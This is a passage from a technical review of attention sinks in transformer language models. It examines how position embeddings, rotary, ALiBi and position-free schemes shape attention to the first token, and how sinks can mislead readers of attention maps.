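| *Control:* swap the directions of the raw position vectors at the same place | 0.557 | 99% |
| *Control:* set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |

A head that spreads its attention evenly would score 0.034 on this measure. The EPE swap therefore reduces the first token's attention to that of an ordinary token, and giving it the second position's vector reduces it to half an even share. Removing the word changes almost nothing, which is strong evidence that GPT-2's sink depends on the position rather than the token.

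For the swap, they measured how far the first token's vector m_1 extends along the direction û_1 of EPE_1. They removed this component and put an equally long one along û_2 in its place, with the reverse operation at position 2:

$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha\hat u_1 + \alpha\hat u_2, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2 + \alpha\hat u_1 - \alpha\hat u_2, \qquad \alpha = m_1\cdot\hat u_1$$

The control does the same with the directions of p_1 and p_2 and leaves the sink in place. This is consistent with the result for GPT-2 XL, where exchanging the raw vectors moved the sink, because Gu and colleagues exchanged them at the input, before any feed-forward block had processed them. In the control, the first block has already turned p_1 into large coordinates.

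Ran-Milo and colleagues describe every component as necessary, but their results support this only for the position vector. The first token still gets seven times an even share of attention without the query bias, and eight times without any feed-forward blocks. Removing all those blocks badly damages the model and eliminates EPE_1, so the raw vector p_1 probably supports part of the sink by itself. They acknowledge that there must be contributors beyond the three they isolated.

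One likely contributor is the term that matches the contents of the two tokens. Dial found that the residual vectors of different positions in the same text have surprisingly high cosine similarities, often above 0.5. If all these vectors share a common part c, then every query contains the constant vector cW_q, which works like a query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest a substitute of this kind for models without a query bias.

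The result for the three coordinates seems to conflict with Li's experiment, in which fixing GPT-2's three largest coordinates at ordinary values left attention to the first token at 55%. The difference may come from normalisation. Li removed the huge values from the stream, so normalisation no longer shrank the first token's other coordinates, and any positional information in them reached the heads at close to normal size. Ran-Milo and colleagues left the huge values in place and cut only the key weights that read them, so the first token's other coordinates stayed tiny. If this is right, GPT-2's position vector can also produce a sink through ordinary coordinates, but nobody has tested this.

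Removing all position vectors leaves more attention on the first token (0.099) than replacing only p_1 (0.017). Without position vectors, the first token is still the only one whose output isn't mixed with other tokens, which may be enough for a weak sink. This result also varied more between inputs than any other, as expected for a model that always had position vectors during training.

### Does the circuit generalise?

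The evidence comes from one small, fully trained model, so it doesn't show when the circuit forms during training. A larger model could use several routes or a different one. Gu and colleagues found that the sink also follows p_1 in GPT-2 XL, but they did not test the query bias or the three coordinates.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that each component is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Sinks form in many models with no query bias, in transformers with no feed-forward blocks, and in models with no positional scheme. The researchers conclude that sinks arise from different circuits in different architectures. A fix that targets one component of a trained model may therefore fail in other models, and a new model may form a sink using whatever components it has.

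This is convincing for the individual parameters, but the circuits in GPT-2 and Llama are similar. In both, an early feed-forward block turns a signal at the first position into a few very large coordinates that the heads learn to match. The circuits differ mainly in that signal, which is a learned vector in GPT-2 and an unmixed attention output in Llama, and in whether a separate bias helps the queries.

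Dial extended the idea of a separate vector for the first position. In a GPT-2-style model, Dial replaced the first token's residual vector with a learned vector after every layer, so the feed-forward blocks no longer had to produce the sink. The values at the first position stayed between −3 and 3, and later tokens still gave it substantial attention. A sink therefore does not need massive activations when each layer has a dedicated vector. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether this improves the model, because the standard runs that Dial trained for comparison diverged at around 8 billion tokens, possibly due to a coding error.

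### Encoders: sinks at both ends

An encoder such as BERT also has absolute position embeddings but no causal mask, so the first token's output is a mixture over the whole text, like any other token's. Every token can attend to the last token, so the last token can be a sink too. This is impossible in a causal model, because no other token can attend to the last one.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found an early parallel to GPT-2's huge coordinates. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 is the smallest value in 96.6% of all token vectors. They traced this to the input, where the coordinate stands out in the first position's embedding but not in the other position embeddings or the word embeddings. The first position always holds BERT's classification token, [CLS], so we cannot tell from this result whether the effect depends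 on the position or the token.

In GPT-2, the huge values mark the first token, whereas in BERT the outlier appears at nearly all tokens after the first normalisation. Luo and colleagues attribute this spread to the normalisation's learned gain, which is the same at every position. Because BERT's outlier is large at nearly every token, a head cannot use it to identify the first token, as it can with coordinate 447 in GPT-2.

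Luo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with and without position embeddings. The outliers disappeared in the version without position embeddings. But that model could not use word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. The outliers may be missing because the model barely learned to predict words.

In *What are you sinking?*, an earlier paper by the group that studied the sink in Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) describe sinks as reference points that let tokens establish their relations to one another. They found such points at both the start and the end of the sequence in two encoders, BERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. The start token was dominant in early layers and the end token in deeper ones.

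Their measurements on XLM-RoBERTa support the idea that sinks change with depth. Sinks are very weak in the early layers. Layer 18 of 24 has the most heads that specialise in a single token, 16 of the 77 such heads, whereas in Llama-3.2-3B the first layer has the most. The highly attended tokens in XLM-RoBERTa receive 67% of the attention on average and 85% in layer 21.

Ruscio and colleagues also compared attention patterns with and without the sinks. Removing the sinks had opposite effects in the middle layers and in the first and last layers, which they take as confirmation of a reference point at each end of the sequence. The test removes all highly attended tokens together, so it cannot separate the effect of the start token from that of the end token.

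They attribute both sinks to the absolute embedding, which marks each position explicitly. This can explain the sink at the start, but hardly the one at the end, because the last token's position varies with sentence length and no single position vector identifies it. The special token that closes the text is a better candidate, since its word embedding is always the same. This fits the sinks that Clark and colleagues found on BERT's two separators, one of which was in the middle of the input. GPT-2 is also evidence against their explanation, because it has an absolute embedding too, but its main sink is at the first position alone.

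## What do rotary, ALiBi and position-free schemes change?

Rotary embedding and ALiBi add position information to the attention scores, while a NoPE model gets it only from the causal mask. In all three, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't mixed with other tokens and can mark it as the first. Later queries must still match its key, though, and the schemes differ in how they score a token a thousand places back.

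### Six schemes in one small model

Gu and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter model with each of six positional schemes, changing nothing else in the design. They measured the sink rate as usual, on 64-token texts without BOS. The model has 80 heads, so each head accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the sink rate.

| Scheme | Sink rate | Average number of sink heads (of 80) | Validation loss |
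|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 20.4% | 16.3 | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal absolute | 32.7% | 26.2 | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.1% | 26.5 | 3.79 |
| Relative bias | 35.5% | 28.4 | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 16.6 | 3.71 |
| Rotary | 18.2% | 14.5 | 3.73 |

Sinks formed in every model, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the positional scheme does not affect whether they emerge. The scheme may affect how many heads have one, since the two models with absolute position vectors have nearly twice as many sink heads as the rotary model. The sinusoidal model matches the learned one even though its vectors for positions 1 and 2 are almost parallel, so a specially trained first vector does not explain the difference. Having any position vector in the residual stream may be enough to increase the number of sink heads.

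The relative-bias model has the highest sink rate, but it hardly learned to predict text. Its perplexity is about 233, compared with 42 for the rotary model. Another poor model, which Gu and colleagues trained with very strong weight decay, had a loss of 5.24 and almost no sinks. The high rate under the relative bias may therefore have a different cause. A learned bias can directly favour long distances, and in a 64-token text the distant tokens are the first few.

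The sink rates of rotary, ALiBi and NoPE differ by only two heads, which is too little to rank them. When Gu and colleagues varied only the weight decay of the rotary model, the sink rate ranged from 15% without decay to 41% at five times the default strength, while the loss rose only from 3.72 to 3.80.

Measuring sinks with a single threshold on 64-token inputs also doesn't show how the schemes behave at longer distances. The models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, but no query in the measurement was more than 63 positions from the first token. These small models also have sinks in only a fifth to a third of their heads. For both reasons, the table would not show whether a scheme prevented half of all heads from using a distant sink.

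### Does the first token have a special rotation?

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio and colleagues group the reference points they see in sinks into three types, which they call frames, and trace the differences to the positional scheme. They describe a centralised frame in Llama, Gemma and Mistral, where each token gives 30–40% of its attention to BOS, a distributed frame in Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, where several tokens receive 10–15% each, and a two-ended frame in encoders.

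In their example, "The cat chased the mouse", "mouse" relates to "cat" through BOS. But BOS cannot carry information from "cat" to "mouse", because the causal mask stops it from attending to "cat". Its value vector is therefore the same in every text. Gu and colleagues' models also did well with an artificial sink whose value was zero. A reference frame could still mean that all queries share one direction with the sink's key, but that is hard to distinguish from the no-op account.

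Ruscio and colleagues argue that rotary models give the first token a privileged status. They count positions from zero, so the first token rotates by an angle of zero and its rotation matrix is the identity. They argue that the queries of later tokens therefore stay better aligned with its key than with other keys.

Rotary scores do not support this. Let R_p be the rotation for position p, and shift every position by the same constant c:

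$$(R_{i+c}\,q_i)\cdot(R_{j+c}\,k_j) = q_i\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k_j) = (R_i\,q_i)\cdot(R_j\,k_j)$$

Ruscio and colleagues themselves state in their 2026 paper that rotary scores depend on two positions only through their difference. Adding the same constant to every position therefore leaves every score in every layer unchanged. The first position gets the identity matrix only because the count starts at 0. If a developer started counting at 7, the first token would rotate like any other token, and the model would produce identical outputs.

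The alignment argument also implies a preference for the current token rather than the first. If a query and a key have the same direction before rotation, they match best at an offset of zero, and the first token is always the furthest one that a query can attend to.

In 64-token texts without BOS, Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotary angle of a random position between 2 and 64 and left all queries and other keys unchanged. The change does not cancel out, because it gives the first key the wrong offset to every query.

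| Model | Sink rate, normal angle | Sink rate, random angle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 15% |

In the four models that had a sink before the shift, the sink rate hardly changes, so the sink does not depend on the first key's exact angle. However, the experiment changes only the key, and a shift of at most 63 positions rotates much of a rotary head's key only slightly, as the next calculation shows.

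Rotary models contain information about absolute position, but it does not come from the rotation. In their 2026 paper, Ruscio and colleagues measured the share of variation in attention scores that absolute positions explain after accounting for the offset. In Llama-3.2-3B, this share was 30% for queries at the first five positions, 8% for the next seven and 0.3% for those after position 200. When they switched the rotation off, the average share over all heads almost tripled, so the rotation mostly hides position information that is already in the residual stream.

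They also removed the causal mask, and the measure fell to 35% of its normal value in this model. They attribute the drop to the softmax denominator, which has more terms for later queries. But they fitted their measure to the scores before the softmax, and a layer's denominator cannot affect its own scores. The mask must therefore act through what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, and the first token gets its unmixed output the same way.

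### How one key can match queries at every distance

If rotation changes the angle between a query and the first token's key, a sink needs a key that matches queries 5 places away as well as queries 2,000 places away. The rotary formula allows this. A head's score is a sum over pairs of coordinates, and pair n contributes

$$\frac{\lVert q^{(n)}\rVert\,\lVert k^{(n)}\rVert}{\sqrt{d_h}}\;\cos(\omega_n\,\Delta-\varphi_n)$$

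where Δ is the distance between query and key, ω_n is the pair's rotation per token, and φ_n is the angle between the unrotated query and key, which training can set. The pairs rotate at very different speeds. The table uses a head with 128 coordinates and the common base of 10,000, and the last column assumes φ_n = 0.

| Pair | Rotation per token (radians) | Rotation over 2,048 tokens | Cosine at 2,048 tokens |
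|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 326 full circles | changes sign every few tokens |
| 33 | 0.01 | 3.3 full circles | changes sign every 314 tokens |
| 49 | 0.001 | 2.05 radians | −0.46 |
| 57 | 0.0003 | 0.65 radians | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | 0.24 radians | 0.97 |

A key in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions would have a positive dot product with queries at some distances and a negative one three tokens later. A key in the slowest-rotating pair keeps 97% of its match over 2,048 tokens. With φ_n set to half the total rotation, it keeps more than 99% at every distance in that range. The head can then use its other pairs for matches that depend on distance.

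This derivation shows that a head can build such a key, but not that trained heads do. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It cites earlier work which found that heads that attend by relative position, such as previous-token heads, mainly use the fast pairs, while heads that match content mainly use the slow ones. In the paper's own experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, slowing the slow pairs further left the average pattern of a previous-token type of head unchanged, but shifted a content-matching head's attention among distant tokens. A sink head resembles the content-matching kind because it has to recognise a particular vector wherever it is.

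Kiya and colleagues' results fit as well. Over 63 positions, pair 33 turns by at most 0.63 radians, so in a head like the one in the table, half of all pairs keep at least 80% of their match after the random shift. Pythia's results are a second hint. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so a sink key in the other three quarters would not depend on position, and its sink rate did not fall when the key's angle changed.

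The head-size experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues may be further evidence. They think sinks are scarce in small heads because those heads have too little room to separate the sink's key from the others, but small heads also lack slow pairs. The table assumes the usual base of 10,000 and the model's context of 4,096 tokens.

| Head dimension | Rotation of the slowest pair over 4,096 tokens | Measured sink rate |
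|---|---|---|
| 8 | 235° | 11% |
| 16 | 74° | 31% |
| 32 | 42° | 41% |
| 64 | 31° | 44% |
| 128 | 27° | 46% |
| 256 | 25° | 52% |

Both columns change most between 8 and 32 dimensions and then level off, as either explanation predicts. To tell the two apart, one could keep the heads at 8 dimensions and raise the base to 1,000,000, which would reduce the slowest pair's rotation to about 7°. If the sinks depend on slow pairs, they should then return.

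By the same reasoning, very long texts should cause trouble. With a base of 10,000 and 128 coordinates, the slowest pair turns a quarter of a circle after about 13,600 tokens, and a key aligned at short distances no longer matches at all. Gelberg and colleagues note that the slowest pairs never complete a circle during training, so a longer text rotates them to angles that did not occur in training. They count at least five such pairs for a head with 64 coordinates at 32,000 tokens, although their formula gives only two.

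### Does Qwen 2.5 have several sinks?

A distributed frame would be the clearest sign that a change to rotary embedding moves the sink, but two papers by Ruscio and colleagues conflict on whether Qwen 2.5 has one. In 2025 they described the model as having several weak reference points. In 2026 they found that in Qwen-2.5-3B, the head that attended most to the first position gave it an average of 99% of its attention in layer 5, 96% in layer 20 and 95% in layer 25.

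Those figures are for the strongest head in each layer, so other heads could still spread their attention. But Kiya and colleagues found that 82% of all heads in the earlier Qwen2-7B have a first-token sink, which makes mostly weak, scattered sinks unlikely. The 2025 definition may explain part of the disagreement, because it counts a token as a sink if a third to a half of the queries give it a weight in the top 10% of all weights. When the first token takes most of the attention, a weight of a few percent can be in the top 10%, so minor tokens can also count as sinks.

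The proposed cause is also doubtful. Both papers say that Qwen 2.5 uses NTK-aware scaling, a method for running a rotary model on longer texts than it trained on. According to Gelberg and colleagues, the method multiplies the rotation speed of pair m by

$$\gamma_m = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\frac{2m}{d_h-2}}, \qquad s=\frac{\text{length of the new text}}{\text{length of the training texts}}$$

For a text within the training length, s is 1 and scaling changes nothing. The 2026 measurements used 256 tokens, and scaling could matter at that length only if the developers had built it into training, which would amount to choosing a larger base.

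The 2025 paper describes the scaling as one factor that slows all pairs equally, but that is position interpolation, a different method. Both methods make the slow pairs rotate even less. A distant query could then match the first token's key more easily, so scaled rotary embedding should favour a single sink over several weak ones. Neither the measurements nor the formula supports a separate kind of sink for scaled rotary models.

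### ALiBi: distant sinks need flat slopes

A rotary head can avoid nearly all of the effect of distance on its scores by using its slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, but an ALiBi head subtracts m·Δ from every score, where m is the head's slope and Δ is the distance. At a distance of 1,000, a head with a slope of 1/2 subtracts 500 from the first token's score, while a head with a slope of 1/256 subtracts only 3.9.

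The real disadvantage is smaller, since the same penalty also lowers the scores of the other old tokens. Suppose the first token's score before the penalty is s higher than every other token's. A query d places after it then gives it the weight

$$\frac{e^{\,s-md}}{e^{\,s-md}+\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}e^{-mk}}$$

With a slope of 1/256 and d = 1,000, the sum in the denominator is about 251, and the first token needs a lead of 9.4 to take half the attention. Without a penalty, the sum would be 1,000 and the required lead 6.9. The table shows the required lead for the eight standard slopes and the distance up to which a lead of 10 is enough. The last column relates to a numerical effect described below.

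| Slope | Penalty at distance 1,000 | Lead needed for half the attention at distance 1,000 | Greatest distance at which a lead of 10 gets half | Weight rounds to zero from distance (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 500 | 501 | 18 | 175 |
| 1/4 | 250 | 252 | 34 | 350 |
| 1/8 | 125 | 127 | 63 | 700 |
| 1/16 | 62.5 | 65 | 115 | 1,400 |
| 1/32 | 31.3 | 35 | 209 | 2,800 |
| 1/64 | 15.6 | 20 | 373 | 5,600 |
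| 1/128 | 7.8 | 12.7 | 659 | 11,200 |
| 1/256 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 1,143 | 22,400 |

With a lead of 10, six of the eight heads can hold a sink throughout a 64-token text, but only the flattest can do so at 1,000 tokens. A steep head behaves much like a head with a short attention window, and Gu and colleagues found that small windows prevent sinks. When a steep head has nothing to contribute, it has to attend to a harmless token nearby or add some noise.

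Head-by-head data on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with ALiBi, are consistent with this. Schallon (2026, *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*) ran a diagnostic prompt through four BLOOM models and counted the heads that give the first position more than half of their attention on average.

| Model | Heads per layer | Heads resting on the first position | Where they concentrate (heads counted from 0) | Slopes of those heads |
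|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 16 | 44% | 9 to 15 | 1/32 to 1/256 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 16 | 36% | 9 to 15 | 1/32 to 1/256 |
| BLOOM-3b | 32 | 38% | 20 to 30 | 1/38 to 1/215 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 32 | 31% | 21 to 30 | 1/45 to 1/215 |

The slopes in the last column follow from Schallon's formula, 2^(−8(h+1)/H) for head h of H. They are among the flattest, and head 15 of 16 has the flattest of all, at 0.0039. This explains the data, because heads with flat slopes can still reach the first token, which is the most distant one. Schallon mistakenly calls these slopes the steepest and argues that the penalty makes distant positions so unattractive that the heads collapse onto the first one. The correction does not explain why the flattest head in the 32-head models, number 31, is outside the band.

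Head 5 in BLOOM-1b7, which has a steeper slope of 1/8, is an intermediate case. It gave the first position between 17% and 67% of its attention across 18 layers. This is consistent with the calculation above for a short prompt, since a lead of 10 is enough up to 63 tokens.

Schallon also claims that ALiBi causes the sinks. To repair the heads, he reset 108 of them to random weights and retrained them for a few passes over a small text collection, after which none had a sink. Perplexity on the retraining text fell from 17.0 to 15.1, but on 12 other prompts it rose from 21.5 to 27.5. The experiment shows that a head can work without a sink for a short time after a reset. It does not test ALiBi, because the repaired heads kept their ALiBi slopes. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, ALiBi produced no more sinks than NoPE.

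ALiBi seems to limit which heads can have a sink. In Kiya and colleagues' tests, 88% of heads in Llama-2-7B, a rotary model, passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with 31% in BLOOM-7b1, an ALiBi model of similar size. The models' training data and test texts also differed, so the positional scheme may not account for the whole gap. Such a limit would also explain why Gu and colleagues' small ALiBi model looked normal, since it had only 17 sink heads in ten layers, fewer than two per layer.

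A few distant sinks can still be important, as in the ALiBi model MPT-7B, whose perplexity rose thirtyfold when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first token from the cache. They renumbered the positions in the 2,048-token cache, so the first token was never more than about 2,000 places back. With the original numbering, the flattest head would subtract about 254 from the first token's attention score at token 65,000, and keeping that token in the cache would be useless. MPT's developers also clamp the bias, which may let more heads reach the first token than the table suggests.

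### When attention weights become exactly zero

*When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) describes a second effect of steep slopes. Once the penalty at some distance is large enough, the exponential in the softmax is too small for the number format and rounds to zero, so the head ignores every token beyond that distance. The paper gives a threshold of −92.2 for bfloat16, a number format common in training, but the distances it lists correspond to −87.3, which the table above also uses.

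They calculate that in a layer with 16 heads, 36.6% of the weights have rounded to zero at a distance of 2,048. At that distance, nine of the 16 heads give the first token no weight. Measurements in BLOOM and other ALiBi models closely matched the calculation.

For sinks, however, the rounding comes much too late to matter. A head with a slope of 1/2 gives the first token less than half of its attention after 18 tokens, but the weight rounds to zero only after about 175. Just before that point, the first token's term in the softmax is about 10^38 times smaller than the current token's, so replacing it with zero doesn't change the output.

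The training experiments in "When Attention Goes Blind" support this reading. Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, with three random seeds each. One variant clamps the bias so that no weight rounds to zero, and another replaces the distance with its logarithm. In one retrieval test, the model has to repeat a passphrase from the start of filler text. In the other, the passphrase is hidden in an ordinary document. The scores are areas under the accuracy curve, so 1 is perfect.

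| Bias | Validation loss | Passphrase in filler, up to 2,048 tokens | Passphrase in filler, beyond 2,048 | Passphrase in a document, up to 2,048 | Passphrase in a document, beyond 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi | 2.846 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Clamped | 2.847 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Logarithmic distance | 2.883 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Clamping removes the rounding and changes little else, and it did not improve any of these scores. The logarithm changes the whole shape of the penalty, and it greatly improved some scores and greatly worsened others. Schröder and colleagues still present the rounding as the failure, though they also found no clear link between the share of zero weights and perplexity in the released models.

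The logarithmic variant of ALiBi would be a good test of the sink calculation. At a distance of 1,000, a head with a slope of 1/2 subtracts only about 3.5, and the first token needs a lead of 7.6 to get half of the attention. Almost every head could then use a distant sink, so the sink rate on long texts should be much higher than under standard ALiBi. Under standard ALiBi, retrieval and sinks also compete for the same heads, because only the flat heads can reach a distant passphrase or the first token.

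### No positional scheme at all

Without a positional scheme, distance doesn't affect how well a query matches the first token's key. The first token therefore doesn't need slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, as it does with rotary, and there is no ALiBi-style distance penalty to lower its score. The causal mask still lets the first token attend only to itself, so its output contains no information from other tokens. Gu and colleagues' model without a positional scheme (NoPE) had a sink rate of 20%, about the same as with ALiBi, and a loss of 3.81, slightly worse than the rotary model's 3.73.

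When Llama 2 and BLOOM lost their sinks in the repeated-token test by Fu and colleagues, their attention spread evenly except for a decline with distance set by each model's positional scheme. Fu and colleagues conclude that relative schemes shape attention weights and do not put position into the hidden states. This is true for identical tokens, but measurements on Llama-3.2-3B show that on ordinary text, traces of position do enter the hidden states through averaging. None of the five models Fu and colleagues tested is a NoPE model, and the five differ in much more than their positional scheme, so the comparison cannot show the scheme's effect on sink strength.

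Gelberg and colleagues studied why NoPE models train more slowly than rotary ones. They define the positional bias of an attention head as

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}=0$$

where α_ij are the attention weights and c_ij is a pattern to look for. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores zero for every pattern. At the start of training, all token embeddings are small and close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a NoPE model, the positional bias and its gradients are then also small in every layer, regardless of the length of the text. A rotary model can have larger gradients from the beginning, because its scores depend on distance even when all tokens are the same. They confirmed this for two patterns, attention to the current token and attention to the previous token.

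A sink is also a positional bias. With c_i1 = 1 and c_ij = −1/(i−1) for all other tokens, A^c measures how much more attention the first token gets than the average of the rest. The theorem therefore covers sinks and predicts that they start to form slowly in NoPE models. But it does not show that rotary embedding speeds up sink formation, because a rotary score depends on distance and the first token's distance is different for each query. Any delay in NoPE models had disappeared by the end of Gu and colleagues' 20,000 training steps.

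Gelberg and colleagues then asked whether a model needs its positional scheme once it has learned to use word order. In a method they call DroPE, they trained a rotary model with half a billion parameters for 14,000 steps, removed the rotation from every layer, and trained it for 2,000 more. Its perplexity caught up with that of a rotary model trained for all 16,000 steps and was lower than that of a model trained without a positional scheme from the start.

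It also worked on finished models. A 360-million-parameter SmolLM, trained on 600 billion tokens, recovered more than 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens of further training. They trained Llama 2 7B for another 20 billion tokens, about 0.5% of its original training by their count.

Removing the positional scheme helped most on texts longer than those in training. In one test, models had to find the value for a given key among many, in texts twice the training length.

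| Model | Correct answers at twice the training length |
|---|---|
| Rotary | 0% |
| Rotary with NTK-aware scaling | 19.4% |
| ALiBi | 0% |
| NoPE from the start | 36.2% |
| Rotary, then removed (DroPE) | 41.6% |

ALiBi's failure fits the calculation above, since only a few heads, those with the smallest slopes, can attend that far back. The distance penalty limits attention to a sink just as it limits attention to a distant fact, so the first token of a long text should also be easier to attend to in models without a positional scheme.

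DroPE removes the rotation from a trained model, so it can directly test whether rotary sinks depend on the slow pairs. The first token is marked by its unmixed output and the early feed-forward blocks, which do not use the rotation, so its massive activations should survive the removal. If its key lies mainly in the slow pairs, queries should still match it, because those pairs had hardly rotated. Heads that attend to the previous token rely on fast pairs and should fail until further training repairs them. Measuring the sink rate before any retraining would show whether the sink depends on the rotation.

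## How do sinks distort the reading of attention patterns?

To learn how a model does a task, researchers often look for a circuit, the small set of heads and feed-forward blocks that perform it. They tend to check attention maps early, because a map shows which tokens each head takes information from. Sinks can lead them to read the bright first column of a map as evidence that the first token strongly affects the output. Conversely, researchers who know that sinks are usually no-ops may ignore the column in cases where it carries information.

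### Weight and contribution

A head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so a token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector. If a query gives most of its attention to a sink with a short value vector and the rest to one word with a long one, the word can contribute more to the output than the sink.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
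|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Word | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The map shows four times as much attention on the first token, but the word contributes five times as much to the output.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues, proposes a measure that corrects this. The head's output at position i is

$$o_i = \sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head has mapped it back to the width of the residual stream. The paper calls the usual practice of looking only at α weight-based analysis. Its own norm-based analysis uses the length ‖αf(x)‖, and it also looks at α and ‖f(x)‖ separately. For sinks the separate figures are useful, because a large α with a tiny ‖f(x)‖ is the mark of a resting head. If both are large, the head is moving something from the first token.

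But a long contribution can still be uninformative. In LLaMA2-7B, sinks add nearly the same vector to every later token, and the rest of the network can learn to offset a constant. If the sink in the table had a value vector of length 1 and its weight stayed between 0.78 and 0.82, its contribution would be twice as long as the word's but would vary by only 0.04 across queries. Subtracting the average contribution before measuring the length would remove this error.

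Length also doesn't capture direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a short vector may matter a lot if later layers respond strongly to its direction. Finally, the measure doesn't show how the sink affects the other tokens. Without the sink, the word in the table would get all the attention and contribute 2 instead of 0.4.

Deleting the first token's column and rescaling the rest of each row can exaggerate small attention weights. If a head gives 97% of its attention to the sink, 2% to one word and 1% to everything else, the rescaled row shows 67% on that word. A mostly inactive head then appears to focus on that word.

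Even in a head that does move something, a high weight on a token doesn't mean the token holds much information about the text. Ruscio and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about from the vector at a single position. At the first position of Qwen-2.5-3B, which received up to 99% of a head's attention, the classifier was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. The causal mask makes this nearly unavoidable, because the first position contains nothing from the later text. The most informative positions, in Mistral, allowed 40% to 42% accuracy. Even the head that attended to them most gave them 0.3% to 0.6% of its attention, close to an even share among 256 tokens (0.4%).

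### When the weight on BOS encodes position

A sink can carry information even if its value vector is constant. The BOS token contributes α_{i1}·v_1 to the output at position i. The vector v_1 is the same in every text, but its coefficient α_{i1} can vary. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the coefficient is 1/3 at the third position and 1/7 at the seventh. A later head can estimate the position from the size of the residual stream's component along v_1.

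The smallest GPT-2 seems to do this when it forms acronyms. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with "WVZ". The capital letter of each noun is a separate token. Four heads, called letter mover heads, attend to the capital that is due next and copy it. For the second and third letters, these heads can use the letters the model has already written. For the first letter, they need information about which of the three capitals comes first.

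When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped GPT-2's learned position vectors for the first and third capitals, the attention of the main letter mover head hardly changed. They then left the vectors alone and, in each head, swapped the attention weight from the first capital to BOS with the weight from the third capital to BOS. When they made this swap together in all the heads where it had reduced the model's preference for the right letter by at least 1%, the letter mover head's attention changed considerably, mostly when the model was predicting the first letter. With both kinds of swap combined, the average prediction for that letter changed from the first capital to the third.

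The swap is a clean test of the signal because it leaves all other weights unchanged, so it changes a head's output only along the value vector of BOS. However, the resulting rows no longer sum to one, so no softmax could produce them.

Swapping the first capital with the second, or the second with the third, had almost no effect. García-Carrasco and colleagues think this is because these tokens are too close together. With BOS at the front, the capitals are at positions 3, 5 and 7, and a head that spread its attention evenly would give BOS 0.33, 0.20 and 0.14 from those positions. The difference in attention to BOS between the first two capitals is two thirds of the difference between the first and third, so closeness explains only part of the result.

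The position vectors still matter, because GPT-2's sink depends on the vector of the first position, which the swap left in place. The model probably uses that vector to mark the start of the text, and the causal mask then makes attention to the start decline with distance.

Models without position vectors might rely on this signal more, but in Llama-3.2-1B the strongest sink heads do not seem to be its main source. When Ruscio and colleagues set the 52 heads that attend most to the first position to zero, the trace of absolute position in the attention scores fell by 8%. It fell by 17% when they did the same to 52 random heads. A likely reason is that a head that gives BOS 99% of its attention at every query carries no information about position. The useful heads would be those whose weight on BOS changes along the text.

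### When the sink's output depends on the first token

In a model that always starts with BOS, the sink's value vector is the same for every text. Qwen models have no BOS token, so the vector depends on the text's first word. Ruscio and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each head's outputs at position 65 on different texts. The table compares the 10% of heads that attend most to the first position with the 10% that attend least.

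| Model | First token | Similarity, heads that attend most to it | Similarity, heads that attend least to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | ordinary word | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In Llama and Mistral, the heads that attend mostly to BOS have by far the most uniform output. In Qwen, the heads that attend mostly to the first token do not have markedly more uniform output than other heads. The output of a Qwen head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token can therefore reveal what that token was.

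Ruscio and colleagues' regression on Qwen gave the same result. It explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main output directions of two heads in one layer, but those directions cover only 61% of the variation in one head's output and 34% in the other's. A third head in the same layer gave the first token 98% of its attention, but the first token explained only 17% of the variation along that head's main output direction.

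The exact percentages are hard to interpret. The prompts differed only in their first token, so the remaining 83% in the third head must reflect the limits of the regression. According to the paper, the 300 first tokens came from a range of about 19,000, so hardly any would occur twice, and a regression on token identity cannot predict the effect of a token missing from its training data. The comparison of output similarity avoids this problem and is the better evidence.

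### When BOS smooths a prediction

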